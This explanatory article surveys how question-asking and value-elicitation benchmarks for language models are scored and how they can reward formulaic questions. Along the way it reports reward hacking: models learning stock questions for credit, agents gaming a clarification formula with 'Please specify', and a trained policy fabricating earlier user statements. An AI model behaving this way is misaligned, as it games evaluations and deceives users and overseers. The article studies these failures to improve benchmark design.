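# Keeping public information-seeking benchmarks from rewarding formulaic question-asking

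## What question-asking benchmarks measure and what makes a question formulaic

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, which lets researchers compare AI systems. Most benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, supply everything a task requires and score only the result. Question-asking benchmarks deliberately leave out information that a person, or a program playing one, can provide. The model has to notice what is missing, ask about it and use the answer. When the missing information is what the person wants or cares about, the benchmark tests active value learning, which means finding out what a person values by choosing what to ask rather than inferring it from data already given.

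Many of these benchmarks are public, so developers can train models on them as well as test with them. A model can then learn to ask stock questions that earn credit without eliciting any information.

### How a test runs

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies a simple version of the procedure to everyday preferences. One language model simulates a user who has a request and one to three preferences that the request does not mention. The model under test sees only the request. Each turn, it asks one question, the simulated user answers briefly and truthfully, and the tested model drafts a full reply outside the conversation. A third language model checks the draft against every hidden preference. The run succeeds as soon as a draft meets all of them, and fails if none does within ten turns. The score is the share of runs that succeed,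 along with the number of turns they took.

In one item, the user wants restaurant tips for Mumbai and avoids spicy food but doesn't say so. GPT-4o-mini asked about favorite cuisines, then fine or casual dining, then dietary restrictions, and so learned the preference on the third turn. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, asked about regions of India, dishes from Maharashtra and local festivals, and didn't reach dietary restrictions until the fifth. Both models are old now, but the item is still instructive because the question that worked is one a waiter might ask anyone. A model that opened every restaurant conversation with it would have learned the preference in one turn, without any skill at working out what this user cared about.

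Much of the measurement in this field comes from programming. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took coding and database tasks and had annotators plant three to five "blockers" in each. A blocker is a piece of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that must be resolved to complete the task correctly. The model discovers these gaps as it works and can put questions to a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. Another language model checks each question against the list of blockers and returns the missing information if the question targets one, or the fixed reply "irrelevant question" if it doesn't. The benchmark scores task success and Ask-F1, which combines the share of questions that hit a blocker with the share of blockers hit. A different approach is to score regret, the loss against a reference questioning strategy. HiL-Bench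 gives good evidence on whether a model notices gaps. It gives weaker evidence on questions about a person's values, because every blocker must have a single unambiguous resolution on file and values often have none.

### Why a model should ask, and when it should not

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who ask for the best way to treat lower back pain. A physical therapist wants anatomical detail and evidence-based protocols, while a patient with no medical background wants a few plain steps. The ideal answer for one would hinder the other, and neither will say upfront which kind they want. A more capable model does not solve this, because the missing information has to come from outside the request. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with a request to book a flight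 to London that leaves out the user's budget and tolerance for layovers.

Asking can also make a response worse. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation on *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark of users' hidden preferences about how an answer should be reasoned and written. In 29% of the models' attempts to elicit preferences, the response matched the user less well than a generic one. A question can also be slower than answering and being corrected. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) weigh the benefit of each question against the burden of asking it. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, answering first was often the better option under this method. So a benchmark cannot treat more questions as better, and it needs some way to judge how much each question is worth.

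### Information gain and value of information

There are two standard accounts. Write θ for the hidden target, here the user's values, and p(θ) for the model's belief about it. Uncertainty is measured as entropy, in bits:

H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

Four equally likely possibilities make 2 bits, two make 1 bit, and certainty is 0. The information gain of a question q is the expected fall in entropy after hearing its answer y:

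IG(q) = H(θ) − Σ p(y | q) H(θ | q, y)

This number also equals the entropy of the answer minus the entropy the answer would still have, on average, if θ were known. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) chooses questions this way. An informative question has an answer that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for someone who knew the target.

The idea goes back to *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), in which Lindley adapted the measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Lindley meant it for experiments that aim to gain knowledge about the world, not to reach a decision. That restriction matters for an assistant because it asks questions in order to do something.

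Value of information is the account that starts from the decision. Let U(θ, a) be how good action a is for a user with values θ. Then

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q) max_a E[U(θ, a) | q, y] − max_a E[U(θ, a)]

A question's value of information is the expected utility of the best action after the answer, minus the expected utility of the best action now. Dong and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question from this value, and their agent stops asking when no candidate question has a result above zero.

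Information value theory comes from Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Howard objected that Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities, so losing a fortune and eating an odd supper carry the same information if they are equally likely. The paper gives the example of a company bidding for a contract, whose own cost lies anywhere between 0 and 1 and whose lowest rival bid lies anywhere between 0 and 2. The rival bid is only one bit more uncertain than the cost, yet learning it raises expected profit by 27/96, compared with 1/96 for learning the cost. Knowing the rival bid lets the company decide whether it wins, while knowing the cost mostly saves it from a bad contract. Learning both raises expected profit by 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate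 gains, which is a problem for any benchmark that values questions one at a time.

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, applied this idea to clarifying questions, crediting 1970 work by Avriel and Williams. They trained a model on about 77,000 posts from technical help forums to rank questions by how useful the likely answers would be. Their formula averages the utility of the post over possible answers and leaves out the second term above, the value of acting now. This omission doesn't affect the ranking, because the missing term is the same for every candidate question, but it means the formula cannot be used to decide when to ask nothing.

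### A worked example

Suppose an older person who has had a fall asks an assistant to arrange care. The two plans are visits from carers at home and a place in a residential home. The assistant considers four value profiles equally likely. They differ in whether the person puts independence or safety first, and in whether the person minds having paid strangers around. The numbers are invented utilities.

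| Profile | Puts first | Paid strangers | Carers at home | Residential home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independence | Does not mind | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | Independence | Minds | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | Safety | Does not mind | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | Safety | Minds | 2 | 7 |
| Average | | | 6 | 5 |

Without asking, the assistant should choose carers at home, for an expected utility of 6. The starting uncertainty is 2 bits.

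Question A is whether the person would rather keep their own routine or have someone close by at all hours. It separates profiles 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the information gain is 1 bit. If the answer is routine, carers at home are worth 9 on average and the residential home 2. If the answer is someone close by, the figures are 3 and 8, so the residential home becomes the best plan. The expected utility after asking is (9 + 8) / 2 = 8.5, and the value of information is 8.5 − 6 = 2.5.

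Question B is whether the person wants carers to treat them with respect. Everybody says yes, so the answer changes neither the belief, which still has 2 bits of uncertainty, nor the plan. Information gain and value of information are both 0.

Question C is whether the person minds having paid strangers around. It separates profiles 1 and 3 from 2 and 4, so it also gains 1 bit. Carers at home are worth 7 and the residential home 6 for people who do not mind, compared with 5 and 4 for people who do. Carers at home are the better choice either way, so the assistant learns how content the person will be, but the answer does not change what it should arrange. The expected utility after asking is (7 + 5) / 2 = 6, the same as without asking, so the value of information is 0.

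A and C are equally good questions when measured by information gain. If answering each question takes time and patience worth 0.5 to the person, A has a net value of 2, while B and C each have a net value of -0.5. B and C are therefore needless, meaning that their expected benefit is smaller than the burden of answering them. A question with an expected benefit of 0.3 would also be needless, even though its answer bears on the decision. "Formulaic" is a narrower term for a question that is asked out of habit or for credit and whose answer does not reduce any uncertainty that matters to the decision.

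However, whether C matters depends on the options. A third plan, in which a niece moves in and no paid carers come, might be worth 7 to people who mind strangers and 4 to people who do not. Carers at home would still be the best choice before asking, but the answer to C would now decide between them and the niece, so its value would rise from 0 to 1. Benchmark designers therefore need to know what the model could have done with the answer before they call a question irrelevant.

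### Five kinds of formulaic question

Some questions ask for information the conversation has already provided. If the person had mentioned a fear of being alone at night, question A would add little or nothing. In an example Choudhury and colleagues give from the guessing game 20 Questions, the answerer has confirmed that the mystery person was born in the 20th century, so asking about the 19th adds nothing. A grader who sees only the question will miss this fault, because it depends on what was said earlier.

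Others have a predictable answer, like question B. These can sound considerate, which is part of their appeal to a grader. There is one exception to keep in mind. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a general framework for assistants that act on their own initiative, *Proactive Service Agents* being its short title, 

treats a change in what the assistant is authorized to do as a separate way for an answer to matter. "Shall I sign the contract?" may get a yes nearly every time and still be worth asking.

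Question C represents questions that are irrelevant to the decision. These are the hardest to catch with a score based on bits because they do reduce uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their value-based method with two uncertainty-based variants on ambiguous factual questions, using GPT-5.4-mini. The variants came close in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Some of the extra questions may reflect when each method stops asking rather than irrelevance, but the direction of the difference is what the arithmetic above would predict.

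A question can also be generic across cases, meaning that it is asked regardless of who the user is or what they have said. This habit shows only over many conversations, because the same question can suit one user and not another. "Do you have any dietary restrictions?" was the right question in the Mumbai item, but it would be useless for a user whose hidden preference was a quiet room. Bose and colleagues looked at pairs of users who gave different answers to the same question. Policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) changed their next question 0–28% of the time, compared with 39–62% for a method that keeps a running estimate of each user's preferences. These preferences concerned style and depth of explanation, not moral values. The same experiments also suggest that generic questions do not always make conversations much less efficient, since adapting the choice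 of question saved only about one question per conversation.

Finally, the person asked may be unable to answer. Rao and Daumé imagine asking someone with a vague Ubuntu problem for an exact kernel version and processor architecture, where "no" or "I do not know" would help very little. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking whether a mystery celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal. The answer has 0.89 bits of entropy, but 0.88 bits remain even if the celebrity's identity is known, so the expected information gain is only 0.01 bits. A scorer that rewarded surprising answers would still rate this question highly. Questions about values carry the same risk. A person asked to weigh independence against safety on a scale of 0 to 100 will give a number, but might give a different one the next day.

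### Goodhart's law

All five kinds become more likely once a benchmark score becomes a training target. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities use them for control. Among models that haven't been trained on a benchmark, a high score and the real skill usually go together. Training on the benchmark favors anything that raises the score, with or without the skill, and a stock question that works often enough is easier to learn than reasoning about a particular person. The score keeps rising while its link to the skill weakens. One possible result is template collapse, in which outputs stay fluent but become nearly the same whatever the input. Bose and colleagues found a cruder one when their reinforcement-learning policy interacted with a simulated user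 that elaborated on every answer. The policy made up things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulated user accepted them.

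## Hidden values and simulated users as test material

To score questions about values, a benchmark needs something to check the result against and someone to answer the questions. The choice of each affects whether stock questions score well.

The older person in the care example puts independence first and minds having paid strangers around. Benchmark designers can write those values into a simulated user's profile. They can instead use a real person's recorded answers to a survey about family, aging and trust. Or they can hold back some of a real person's choices, such as which of several care plans the person picked, and score the model on how many it predicts after asking its questions.

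### Written profiles

The latent-preference benchmark that Tsaknakis and colleagues released in October 2025 relies on written profiles. It has three tasks. In one, the user makes a personal request like the Mumbai item. In another, the user has two or three preferences about the summary of a news story, encyclopedia article, physics paper or patent. The last is 20 Questions, in which the model guesses an object. GPT-4o played both the user and the judge, and the four models tested were small and are now old.

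Success depended more on the topic than on the model. With three hidden preferences, the models satisfied 87–93% of users with medical requests but 17–50% of shoppers. Success on summaries with three preferences ranged from 44% to 93%. In 20 Questions, Claude-3.5-Haiku found 90% of the fruits when it knew the object was a fruit, and 7% when it didn't. Animals were easier to find without a known topic because most models open by asking whether the object is alive, which is a stock question but also a good one. The samples are small, with ten users per topic in the personal requests and three runs of each.

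These scores depend on more than a model's questions. The most common errors were forgetting a preference the model had already uncovered, or applying it only in part. The judge, GPT-4o, was also unreliable. It followed its judging instructions in only 74% of conversations, according to a majority vote of three Claude models.

When a user's profile contains only one to three common preferences, a short checklist of common questions is a good strategy. The profile in the Mumbai item contains only the aversion to spicy food, so GPT-4o had to make up every other answer. It told GPT-4o-mini that it especially liked Indian, Italian and Chinese food, and told Mistral-7B-Instruct that it wanted butter chicken, biryani and paneer tikka. A real diner's answer about favorite dishes would help with choosing a restaurant, but here it didn't affect the score. Only the question about dietary restrictions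 did, and all four models eventually asked it.

Choudhury and colleagues used much richer profiles in a test of BED-LLM, their method for choosing questions by information gain. They had OpenAI's o3 model turn the film ratings of each of 200 real people in MovieLens, a public dataset, into a paragraph about what that person likes, tolerates and dislikes. An answering model received the paragraph, and the questioner could ask it five multiple-choice questions, each with "none of the above" as the last option. The questioner recommended ten films after every answer, and the answering model then rated each film from 1 to 5 for how well it fit the paragraph.

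At each turn, BED-LLM generates several user profiles that fit the answers so far, then asks whichever of eight candidate questions should best tell them apart. Its recommendations were rated higher than those the same model made when simply told to ask informative questions, and the difference was clearest when the questioner and the answerer came from different model families. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer did no better than the simple instruction. This supports scoring questions by information gain rather than by how surprising the answers are.

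However, the test no longer uses the real ratings once o3 has written its paragraph. A recommendation counts as good if a language model rates it as suiting a profile written by another language model, even if the real person gave that film one star. The experiment shows that BED-LLM is better at recovering a written profile. Hiding a few of the original ratings and asking the questioner to predict them would have been a harder test and closer to the purpose of a recommendation.

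### Recorded answers and held-out choices

In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) ran a test of that kind on values. They used data from the World Values Survey, which covers religion, politics, ethics, immigration and trust internationally. Their sample was 5,652 respondents from the United States and Britain, who had each answered about 130 of 226 statements. For each of the 848 people in the test group, the researchers hid eight answers for scoring and let VISTA choose its questions from a pool of 131 items. They didn't need a simulated user because each reply was the person's own survey answer.

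VISTA turns the answers so far into an estimate of the person's values, with a measure of uncertainty. It then scores every unasked question q by how much the answer should reveal about the answers it will have to predict:

score(q) = I(y_q ; y_target | answers so far)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits one answer is expected to provide about another. Unlike information gain about the whole profile, this score is zero for a question that reveals nothing about the choices at stake. VISTA stops when the best remaining score falls below a set fraction of the best initial score, and the researchers tuned that fraction on other respondents.

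With one question, VISTA recovered 43.5% of the accuracy gain that a person's full set of answers would bring. With two, it recovered 70.1%. It stopped after an average of 8.1 questions, or 6.2% of the question pool, with 93.5% of the gain. Standard adaptive testing, which places each person on a single scale, stopped after 6.7 questions with 31.2%. On PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans' opinions and general beliefs about the world, VISTA needed a quarter of the pool to recover 62.5% of the gain.

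Even having all of a person's available answers improves prediction only slightly, though. In the World Values Survey, VISTA's value model predicted 78.9% of a person's hidden answers when given all the available ones, and 72.7% when given only the population average. A model that asks nothing and guesses the usual answer therefore gets most items right, so a benchmark that reported raw accuracy would make every questioner look good. On items that divide people more evenly, the figures were 71.1% and 58.7%, which leaves about twice as much room to tell good questions from bad.

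VISTA knows nothing about a person before the first answer, so it should open with much the same question for everyone. That question still recovers over two-fifths of the gain. Repetition alone is therefore weak evidence that a question is formulaic. Held-out choices add a test of whether the repeated question helps predict anything.

A large limitation for benchmark designers is that VISTA only selects questions from a fixed list. A chatbot in conversation can ask anything, and the survey has no recorded answer to most of what it might ask. Designers would have to recruit people to answer those questions or go back to a simulated user.

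### Early work on moral questions

Two earlier projects dealt with moral questions directly. In 2023 Li, Tamkin, Goodman and Andreas introduced GATE (generative active task elicitation), in which a language model interviews people in ordinary language to find out what they want, including on moral questions. STaR-GATE (2024) built on this idea by training language models to ask clarifying questions. Choudhury and colleagues use simple GATE-style prompting as a baseline for BED-LLM.

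Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, trained a model to ask about everyday moral situations, such as lying to a friend. Their reward depends on whether an answer could change the verdict. For each question, one model imagines an answer that would strengthen the default moral judgment and another answer that would weaken it. Delphi, a model trained to judge everyday actions, then assigns probabilities to "bad", "ok" and "good" in each case. If P_s and P_w are the two sets of probabilities, the reward is their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

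r = H((P_s + P_w) / 2) − (H(P_s) + H(P_w)) / 2

This is the information gain about Delphi's verdict if the two imagined answers are equally likely. "When did you offer the coffee?" scores low because the verdict hardly depends on the time. A question like "Who did you offer it to?" scores higher because the verdict could change if the recipient was a toddler rather than a colleague. Human raters found the trained model's questions relevant and informative more often than competing systems' questions.

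The weakness of this reward is that it treats the answers as equally likely. Suppose the question is why someone lied to a friend, and the answer that would excuse the lie is that it saved the friend's life. If Delphi is certain of "good" after that answer and certain of "bad" after any other, the reward is the maximum of 1 bit. But if only one liar in a hundred has that excuse, the actual information gain is 0.08 bits. Almost any act has some imaginable excuse, so this reward may favor a habit of asking "why?". Consistent with this, "why" was the most common opening word in the dataset among questions for which GPT-3 could link both a strengthening and a weakening answer to the same situation.

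Work on moral dilemmas lags behind work on surveys. Xu and colleagues identify UniMoral, a dataset of dilemmas with people's choices and moral profiles, as a direct test of whether values learned from a survey carry over to concrete cases, but they leave that test to future work.

### Generous and strict users

A simulated user who reveals too much can undo a careful choice of profile or survey. If the tested model opens the care conversation with "Tell me more about yourself", a generous simulated user would reply that she values her independence, dislikes strangers in the house and once had a bad experience in a hospital. The opener would then earn full credit, although it would suit any conversation. A strict user would say only that she is 82 and lives alone, and would hold back the rest until the model asked a better question.

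Tsaknakis and colleagues tested a more forthcoming user in a variant of the summary task. The model showed its draft each turn, and the user could either answer the model's question or comment on the draft. Success rates rose in every comparison.

| Text | Model | User only answers | User may also comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Claude-3.5-Haiku | 78% | 98% |
| News | GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 100% |
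| Wikipedia | Claude-3.5-Haiku | 67% | 80% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 98% |
| Patents | Claude-3.5-Haiku | 80% | 96% |
| Patents | GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 100% |

This could happen without the questions improving. In one conversation about an injured dog, the model asked whether to add detail on medical procedures or the dog's prognosis. The user ignored the question and requested more about fundraising, which was one of the hidden preferences. Feedback on drafts is realistic and useful, but a benchmark that allows it no longer measures the quality of the questions.

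Even the simulated user that was only supposed to answer questions leaked information. In one exchange, the model asked whether the summary should focus on the dog's survival story or on animal resilience in general. The user chose neither and revealed another hidden preference, that it wanted the medical details, so the poorly aimed question earned the same credit as a good one.

AskBench tries to prevent this with an explicit rule. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, built it from existing exam questions in mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. In half of its 800 items, a language model removed details that the answer depends on and listed them as checkpoints. The simulated user has the list but is instructed to answer only the immediate question, volunteer nothing and avoid copying from its notes. A checkpoint counts as resolved only if the user has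 stated or confirmed it.

One example reduces a detailed case to a patient with chest pain and asks for the diagnosis. It leaves out the patient's age, the history of diabetes and high blood pressure, the sudden onset of the pain, and the findings of the heart tracing. The rule stops the user from revealing all these details after a vague opener, if the language model playing the user follows it. The rule does not stop a model from asking a single question that lists everything on a clinic's intake form. In the training scheme that accompanies AskBench, a question that covers every checkpoint earns the top reward of 1.0, compared with 0.8 for one that covers only some. Rewarding bundled questions is defensible because they save the user time, but a model could learn to ask every patient the same long question.

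The rule also depends on how a language model interprets each question. Zhao and colleagues had three models judge the same 50 conversations. The judges agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 96–98% of cases, but exact agreement on which checkpoints a question had addressed was 60–80%. Credit for questions depends on that second judgment. The researchers also tried two other models as the simulated user and found similar average statistics. This suggests little overall drift, but it does not show that each simulated user would reveal the same facts in reply to the same question.

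HiL-Bench, the coding and database benchmark with planted blockers, is stricter because its answering side cannot converse freely (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*). Its ask_human tool uses a registry that holds, for each blocker, a description of the gap, the exact answer and various questions that would count as asking for it. A fixed copy of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct compares the model's question with these entries, and the tool returns either the stored answer, word for word, or "irrelevant question".

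Under this arrangement, the judge rejects questions that name a general topic without identifying a specific gap, so "Tell me more" earns no credit. A question that covers several blockers gets the answer only to the one it targets most directly. This closes the loophole that AskBench leaves open for long lists, but it also penalizes combining three related points in one message, as a considerate colleague might.

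To check the judge, two people labeled questions from AI agents as relevant or irrelevant to each blocker, and a third settled disagreements. The judge's precision was 97%, so nearly all the questions it accepted were relevant. Its recall was 91%, so it wrongly rejected about one relevant question in eleven. Elfeki and colleagues write that they aimed for higher precision because wrong rejections do more damage than wrong acceptances. But wrong rejections lower recall, not precision, so by their own reasoning recall matters more, and it is the lower of the two figures. Where recall on a task was below 80%, they added new phrasings until it passed 85%.

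At a 9% error rate, a model that asks one good question for each of four blockers has about a 31% chance (1 − 0.91⁴) of the tool rejecting at least one, assuming the errors are independent. The model can rephrase and try again, but the rejection lowers its precision, and the fixed reply doesn't indicate that only the wording was at fault.

### The cost of strictness

The judge's errors concern blockers that are in the registry. Another kind of failure occurs when a good question has no entry there. The tool then replies as it would to nonsense, so a model in training learns not to ask.

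HiL-Bench's designers kept a task only if at least one strong model could solve it about 90% of the time once it had every registered answer, so other questions are probably unnecessary. AskBench offers less assurance, since five of 50 audited checkpoint lists failed a check that they included every decisive point. Values have no equivalent of a program that passes its tests, so nobody can show that a list of a person's relevant values is complete.

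The questions people ask suggest that such lists would leave out a lot. Pyatkin and colleagues showed each of 6,425 everyday situations to five people and asked what they would want to know before giving advice. Two or more people wrote exactly the same question in only 10% of the situations. Some of the variety is just wording. When the situation was tipping people decently, three of the five asked about the quality of the service in different words, but another asked whether the person could afford to tip, which is a separate and sensible consideration. A registry written by any one of these people would probably have marked some of the others' questions as irrelevant.

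It would help if the simulated user answered any reasonable question from a detailed profile, while the benchmark gave credit only when the answer improved the final decision. The unregistered question would then use up a turn but could still earn credit. The drawback is that a model would invent whatever the profile doesn't contain, as happens in the Mumbai item.

### Why values have no answer key

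A person's values may not be settled before the conversation, whereas a missing software setting has a correct value that somebody can look up. Someone who has never thought about residential care may work out what matters to them while answering, and might have reached different conclusions if the questions had come in a different order. Psychologists call this preference construction. The record a benchmark checks against can therefore depend partly on the questions used to create it.

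Leading questions make this worse. Pyatkin and colleagues told their annotators to avoid yes-or-no questions where possible, because "Do you intend to give it to a kid?" suggests an answer and "Who is it for?" does not. A simulated user with a fixed profile cannot reveal this fault, so a model can develop a habit of asking leading questions without losing points. When the model in the injured-dog conversation offered two options, the simulated user rejected both and stated the preference on its list. Many real people would have picked one of the two, and the benchmark would have recorded that choice as their preference.

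A natural alternative is to score predictions of later choices instead of trying to record values. This solves some of the problem, because nobody has to write a registry and an unexpected question earns credit if it improves the predictions. In VISTA's tests, the system being tested also could not influence the answers, because they came from a survey people had taken years before.

But the evidence that survey answers can stand in for values is mixed. The main dimension that VISTA found in the World Values Survey data correlated at 0.49 with scores on a separate moral questionnaire that the system had never seen. However, VISTA's advantage over population averages shrinks when it predicts opinions on topics less related to the questions people answered. Given 18 answers about general beliefs, such as whether the world is safe, its value model predicted 63.2% of people's opinions on medicine,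 science and risk, compared with 61.5% from population averages. Xu and colleagues also cite research in which general moral values predict everyday behavior less well than values tied to a context. They add that people answer long surveys with less and less care, which adds noise to the answers used to score the predictions.

Such a benchmark needs many people because the gains it measures are small. In VISTA's World Values Survey test, the full benefit of knowing someone's answers was about six percentage points of accuracy, and the margin of error with 848 people was about one point. The test could not distinguish two questioners that differ by a tenth of that benefit. Noise also limits what a perfect questioner could achieve. Another VISTA test used simulated diners who choose inconsistently, and even a method given their exact tastes could predict only 66% of their choices. Nobody knows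 the corresponding limit for real people.

A model could question live participants freely, but it matters when they choose between care plans. If they choose after the conversation, a model can raise its score by persuading them of a view and then predicting it. If they choose beforehand, the score penalizes a conversation that helped someone change their mind for good reasons. Recording choices at both points would at least show how much they changed. A comparison group that answered a neutral questionnaire would help show how much of that change came from the model's questions.

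## Scoring rules that charge for needless questions

A benchmark with hidden information and someone to answer questions about it also needs a rule for scoring each conversation. Some rules rate the wording of a question. Others give credit for asking any question, count how many listed pieces of missing information the questions address, or score the whole conversation and subtract a penalty for the questions asked. Formulaic questions can score points under any of these rules, but they score the most when the rule ignores how useful the answer was. The evidence comes from business queries, trivia, shopping, coding and office work, and hardly any of it concerns human values.

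### Rating how a question sounds

In *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2025) used one language model to ask questions, another to play the user and a third to grade the conversation. The 200 test conversations were about supply chains. A typical one opened with a vague request, "What is the forecast?", that stood for a fuller one, such as the sales forecast for one product at one warehouse next month. The grader was given both the vague and the full request and rated the questions from 1 to 5. The tested model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 4.48 for relevance, 4.25 for clarity and 4.15 for completeness, and recovered the full request in 87% of conversations.

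The completeness rating drops by a point for each violation, such as failing to ask about a necessary detail, but it doesn't drop when the model asks about an unnecessary one. A model can therefore ask for the product, the site and the date every time. If the user has no particular site in mind, the simulated user replies that the site is not specified, and the question still looks relevant because forecasts often depend on the site. The researchers report that conversations averaged 4.83 turns, but they don't deduct points for the number of turns. The model must also get the user's explicit confirmation before it submits the request, even if the opening query already contained every value. Some requests deserve a confirmation, but requiring one every time teaches models to ask for it by rote.

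To check the grader, one author rated 50 conversations for completeness, and those ratings correlated with the grader's at 0.87. Nobody checked the relevance ratings, which would have to detect needless questions.

Another way to judge form is to compare the model's question with a reference question. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) did this in *CLAIM* for a model they had trained to decide when and what to ask about vague everyday queries. They converted both questions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how closely the two matched. They also had a language model judge whether both questions asked for the same type of missing information.

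These two measures diverged on CLAMBER, a public set of ambiguous queries. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model without special training, scored 63.8 out of 100 for similarity and asked about the right dimension 33% of the time. CLAIM asked about the right dimension 64% of the time, but its similarity score was only 1.7 points higher, at 65.5. A question like "What kind of gift are you looking for?" would resemble most reference questions about gifts, whether or not the model needs to know the kind of gift.

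Checking the dimension is better, but it assumes that each query has only one correct thing to ask about. Someone who wants coffee shop recommendations may have left out a location, a budget and a need for quiet, and the reference question will usually cover only one of these.

Yang and colleagues used a stricter rule to select CLAIM's own training data. For each candidate question, a language model made up the user's answer, and five models then responded to the query with that answer added. The team kept the question that most reduced disagreement among the five, which amounts to estimating information gain from a single imagined answer. When they chose training questions without this step, accuracy on the dimension fell from 55% to 43% on another test set, even though that dimension is scored from the question alone, not from what the answer changes.

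### Rewarding the act of asking

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, ran AI agents on 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or transcribing audio. Each task has a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. The researchers combined five models with four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees), for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents could ask for clarification, but nobody replied. To estimate how much a reply would have helped, the researchers took every run that contained a request and replaced its result with the same agent's average result on the complete version:

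estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

Here C is 1 if the run contains a request and 0 if it doesn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded, and F is the share of the agent's three complete-version runs that succeeded.

This formula would be easy to exploit if it were used as a score. One agent whose task was missing a goal reported that it had no concrete goal and added "Please specify", which counts as a request. The formula treats that agent as if it had received the entire specification, including everything it didn't ask about. When the constraints were missing, none of the 2,880 runs succeeded, because every agent that finished the work also broke a rule it had not been given. If the agents had added "Please specify" in each of those runs, their estimated success rate would have been 76.5%, the average for the complete versions. The formula also ignores whatever an agent did before asking,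 so an agent could open a forbidden file, then ask a question, and have no violation recorded.

Huang, Li and colleagues do not use the formula this way. They present the results as clarification opportunities, state the assumption that a reply restores all the missing information, and report observed success separately. They avoided a simulated user because its habits would have affected the comparison.

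Even so, the estimate reverses the order of two harnesses. Agents on NullClaw succeeded in 19.9% of the underspecified runs, compared with 22.2% on Codex, but the estimates are 36.0% for NullClaw and 29.6% for Codex. NullClaw's estimate is higher because its agents made requests in 26.6% of runs, compared with 10.7% for Codex agents, even though the estimated gain per request was higher on Codex.

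### Counting hits on registered gaps

HiL-Bench gives credit only for questions that address one of a task's registered blockers. Elfeki and colleagues built 300 tasks, half of them software repairs from the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark and half database questions from the BIRD benchmark. Of the 1,131 blockers in these tasks, 42% are missing values, as when a request for the number of "quick pit stops" includes no time limit. Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a filter for "countries in the Middle East". The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for northern California schools that names southern ones.

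Several construction rules work against stock questions and lucky guesses. The answer to a blocker must not appear in the files, and resolving one blocker must not give away another. Annotators were not allowed to use values that an experienced developer would guess, such as three retries or port 8080. Models without the question tool had to fail a task at least 95% of the time, and human auditors reviewed each task in five or six rounds.

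The best protection against formulaic questions is that most blockers become apparent only during the work. An agent may have to open the database and find seven similar rating columns before it can tell that "overall rating" needs explaining. To test this, Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database task descriptions and the question tool, but no way to look at the data. The share of blockers its questions addressed fell from 63% to 11%, so a list of standard opening questions would probably do badly too. However, they tested only one model, and it had not trained on the benchmark. A model trained on the public tasks could learn which kinds of gap the annotators tended to plant.

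The main results date from April 2026, and newer models have since overtaken all four models tested. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Tasks | Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 1.0 | 25% | 15% | 19% |
| Database | GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 1.7 | 38% | 23% | 29% |
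| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 6.6 | 47% | 60% | 53% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 4.5 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Coding | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 1.5 | 69% | 26% | 36% |
| Coding | GPT-5.4-Pro | 64% | 2% | 1.8 | 61% | 31% | 38% |
| Coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 2.7 | 57% | 38% | 42% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 4.7 | 28% | 36% | 28% |

The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task, although every task had at least three blockers. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but more than half of them didn't address a blocker. Claude often noticed that it lacked something but didn't act on it. In 45% of one category of its database failures without the question tool, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

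Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P), the share of questions that hit a blocker, and recall (R), the share of blockers hit:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

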